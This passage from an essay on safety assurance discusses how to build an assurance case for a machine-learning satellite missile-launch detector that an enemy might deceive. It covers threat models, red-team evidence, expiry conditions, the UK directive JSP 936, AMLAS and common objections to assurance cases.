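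Bloomfield and colleagues start from an outline safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump, and work out how the possibility of an attack would change it. They add an explicit threat model covering who the attackers are and what resources they have. They split the main claim into one about the device now and one about its future, and extend the second to malicious events. As attackers improve, protection weakens, which may shorten the equipment's useful life. They also add a claim that the system does not leak information useful to an attacker. *Security-Informed Safety*, a separate paper by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, applies the approach to a smart device.

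### A fragment for the launch detector

An assurance case for the satellite detector could begin by claiming that, until the case expires, operators may alert commanders based on a launch report, but nobody may take further action unless radar confirms the report.

Next, the threat model assumes that the enemy is a state that wants to cause a false report during a crisis. It can build heat sources and fly rockets, knows how the detector works and has a copy of the trained network. The threat model also assumes that the enemy cannot alter data between the satellite and the command centre, because a separate case covers that link. Four smaller claims then support the main claim.

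| Claim | Evidence | Warrant | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes cause less than one false report a year | Three years of withheld images with no false report | Next year's scenes will resemble those of the past three | The satellite moves, or a new kind of source appears |
| Sensor faults do not produce launch reports | Engineers introduce 500 faults, and the software flags every one | The 500 cover all the ways engineers know the parts can fail | A new kind of fault |
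| The detector has at least a 90 per cent chance of withstanding one week of enemy work | A team with a copy of the network tries for 30 weeks and fails | The team is as capable as the enemy, and each week has the same chance of success | The enemy has more time or better ideas |
| The detector in service is the one the testers examined | The digital fingerprints of the two software files match | Any change to the file would change its fingerprint | Someone replaces the sensor or computer but leaves the file alone |

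The third claim is very weak. By the rule *T* ≈ 28*e*, 30 weeks of failed attacks justify confidence in the detector against only about one week of equally skilled work. The detector may be much harder to beat than that, but the evidence does not show it. If the air force were told only that an expert team had attacked the detector for seven months without success, it might conclude that the detector was secure.

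The main claim therefore has to depend on radar confirmation. A heat source on the ground would then no longer be enough to deceive the detector, and the enemy would probably have to fly a rocket.

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish resilience to the threats a system was designed for from resilience to threats beyond its design. Here, the opposing team's tests address the first kind, and restricting what anyone may do with an unconfirmed report provides some of the second.

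The case also needs conditions under which it lapses. For this detector, it would expire when any of the following happens:

- Developers retrain the network, or engineers change the sensor or its computer.
- Controllers move the satellite.
- Intelligence officers learn that an enemy has tested a new kind of imitation.
- Operators receive a launch report that nobody can explain.
- The radar that confirms reports stops working.
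- A year passes since the opposing team's last attempt.

Nobody can switch off missile warning while engineers gather new evidence, so the case must also specify what operators do when the case lapses. They might fall back on an older, engineer-written rule based on brightness and motion, and have a person check the raw images before anyone passes on an alert. This fallback would be slower and might miss faint launches, but its weaknesses would be familiar.

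Some kinds of evidence take much longer to renew than others. Three years of images, at one a second, comes to about 95 million. A computer that processes 1,000 a second could replay them all through a retrained network in little more than a day, though the developers still must not use the results to choose between versions. Renewing the evidence from 30 weeks of attacks would take another 30 weeks.

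If engineers retrain the network to reject a newly discovered imitation, the air force could therefore have good evidence within a day about how the network handles clouds, but its evidence about enemy imitations could remain weak until the following year. It can strengthen that evidence by rerunning every attack that worked on earlier versions, which might take a few days. Until the full search for successful imitations is complete, it should make a weaker claim about the network's resistance to them.

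The fragment deals only with false reports. A complete case would also need claims about an enemy who tries to hide a launch, and the two sets of claims would sometimes conflict. Raising the detector's threshold, for instance, would strengthen the claims about false reports but weaken those about hidden launches.

### What JSP 936 and AMLAS ask about an enemy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, comes closer than the civil standards to requiring this kind of argument. It marks compulsory steps "must" and recommended ones "should", and several of the compulsory steps concern an adversary.

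Teams must analyse reasonable security threats, including tampering with the data used to develop the AI, and should extend the analysis to the supply chain. They must also consider errors an enemy causes when the AI is "induced to provide an incorrect output due to a misleading input". On a plain reading, that covers a false launch staged in front of a satellite, a case that the civil safety and security standards both tend to omit. Teams must tell whoever owns the risk about any weakness they cannot remove.

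The directive also requires teams to demonstrate that the AI behaves safely outside the conditions it was designed for. They must assure its behaviour wherever they can reasonably expect it to leave those conditions, including because of enemy action. They must consider whether a failing system should shut down safely or keep operating, as in the lift problem. After each update they must test old behaviour as well as new, and in service they must monitor both the AI and its environment.

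Every major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for this work, and UK Defence Journal reports that all have now appointed one. The most serious ethical risks go to one of the department's top officials or, exceptionally, to ministers. The directive forbids using AI where the problems of assuring a system are too great, which gives the air force a kind of stopping rule, but with no numerical threshold.

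The directive requires a separate team to verify the model on separate data, but it does not require anyone to attack the model as an enemy would. Developers could therefore meet the requirement about misleading inputs with a thorough written analysis and no attacks. The directive also allows a team to argue that a new AI system is no riskier than the one it replaces. A learned launch detector could match an older rule on every past launch and still be much easier for a computer search to deceive, so the comparison should include attacks designed for each. The ministry describes the directive as an aiming point because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

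Britain would also have difficulty assessing the detector if it were American. Under JSP 936, the responsible British officer must be satisfied that AI developed abroad meets UK policy. The officer would need to see evidence about attacks, but the Americans would have good reason to keep that evidence secret.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, helps developers build a safety argument for a learned component. They start from the wider system's safety requirements for the component and work through the data and the model to deployment. The argument covers enemy action only if those requirements already include it, for example by specifying imitations that the detector must reject. AMLAS could therefore organise much of the evidence in the fragment, but it would not replace the threat model.

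American guidance is taking a similar approach. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising the evidence for US military AI around explicit claims, with a final phase for maintaining assurance once the system is in use. But *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the core testing guidance for software programmes does not contain all the AI-specific material they need. Much of it is in supplementary guidance, which a hurried programme office could overlook.

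### Objections to assurance cases

Two competent reviewers may disagree about the same assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with people who would have to use such cases, treats the lack of objective acceptance criteria as a central problem. It also notes that developing or auditing a case for AI demands a high level of expertise in both safety and data science. A reviewer of the launch detector would need to understand deception as well, and few people know all three subjects.

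Disagreement between reviewers is less of a problem if the case shows what they disagree about. Two reviewers of the fragment could dispute whether the opposing team was as capable as the enemy, and the air force could then hire a better team. If they had only a single pass mark, they might never discover that they disagreed about the team's capability.

Suppliers can also hide parts of a case to protect their designs or, for a warning detector, to protect secrets about enemy capabilities. A reviewer might then see the claim that the detector resists imitation but not the evidence for it, which is classified. The remedy is to let someone with clearance, who answers to neither the supplier nor the programme office, read the hidden part and report whether it supports the claim.

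A more damaging objection is that people write assurance cases to get approval, so they collect evidence in favour and stop. In 2006, for example, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe anyway. Missile-warning satellites have an even longer record, which could lead people to assume that they are safe from deception.

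Having the team that attacks the detector write the part about the enemy would reduce this risk. That team would word the claim about imitation and decide how strongly its results supported it, and the developers could not change the wording. The team has little reason to exaggerate the detector's strength, since its reputation depends on finding weaknesses.

Specialists in deception might still object that their work would become one entry among many in a document controlled by safety engineers. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance on how to structure a joint argument, was written because little such advice existed, so there is little experience to show whether the two groups can share one case. If they keep separate cases, each group should at least state which hazards it leaves to the other. An air force could then check that one of them had taken responsibility for guarding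 against a false launch staged in front of the sensor.
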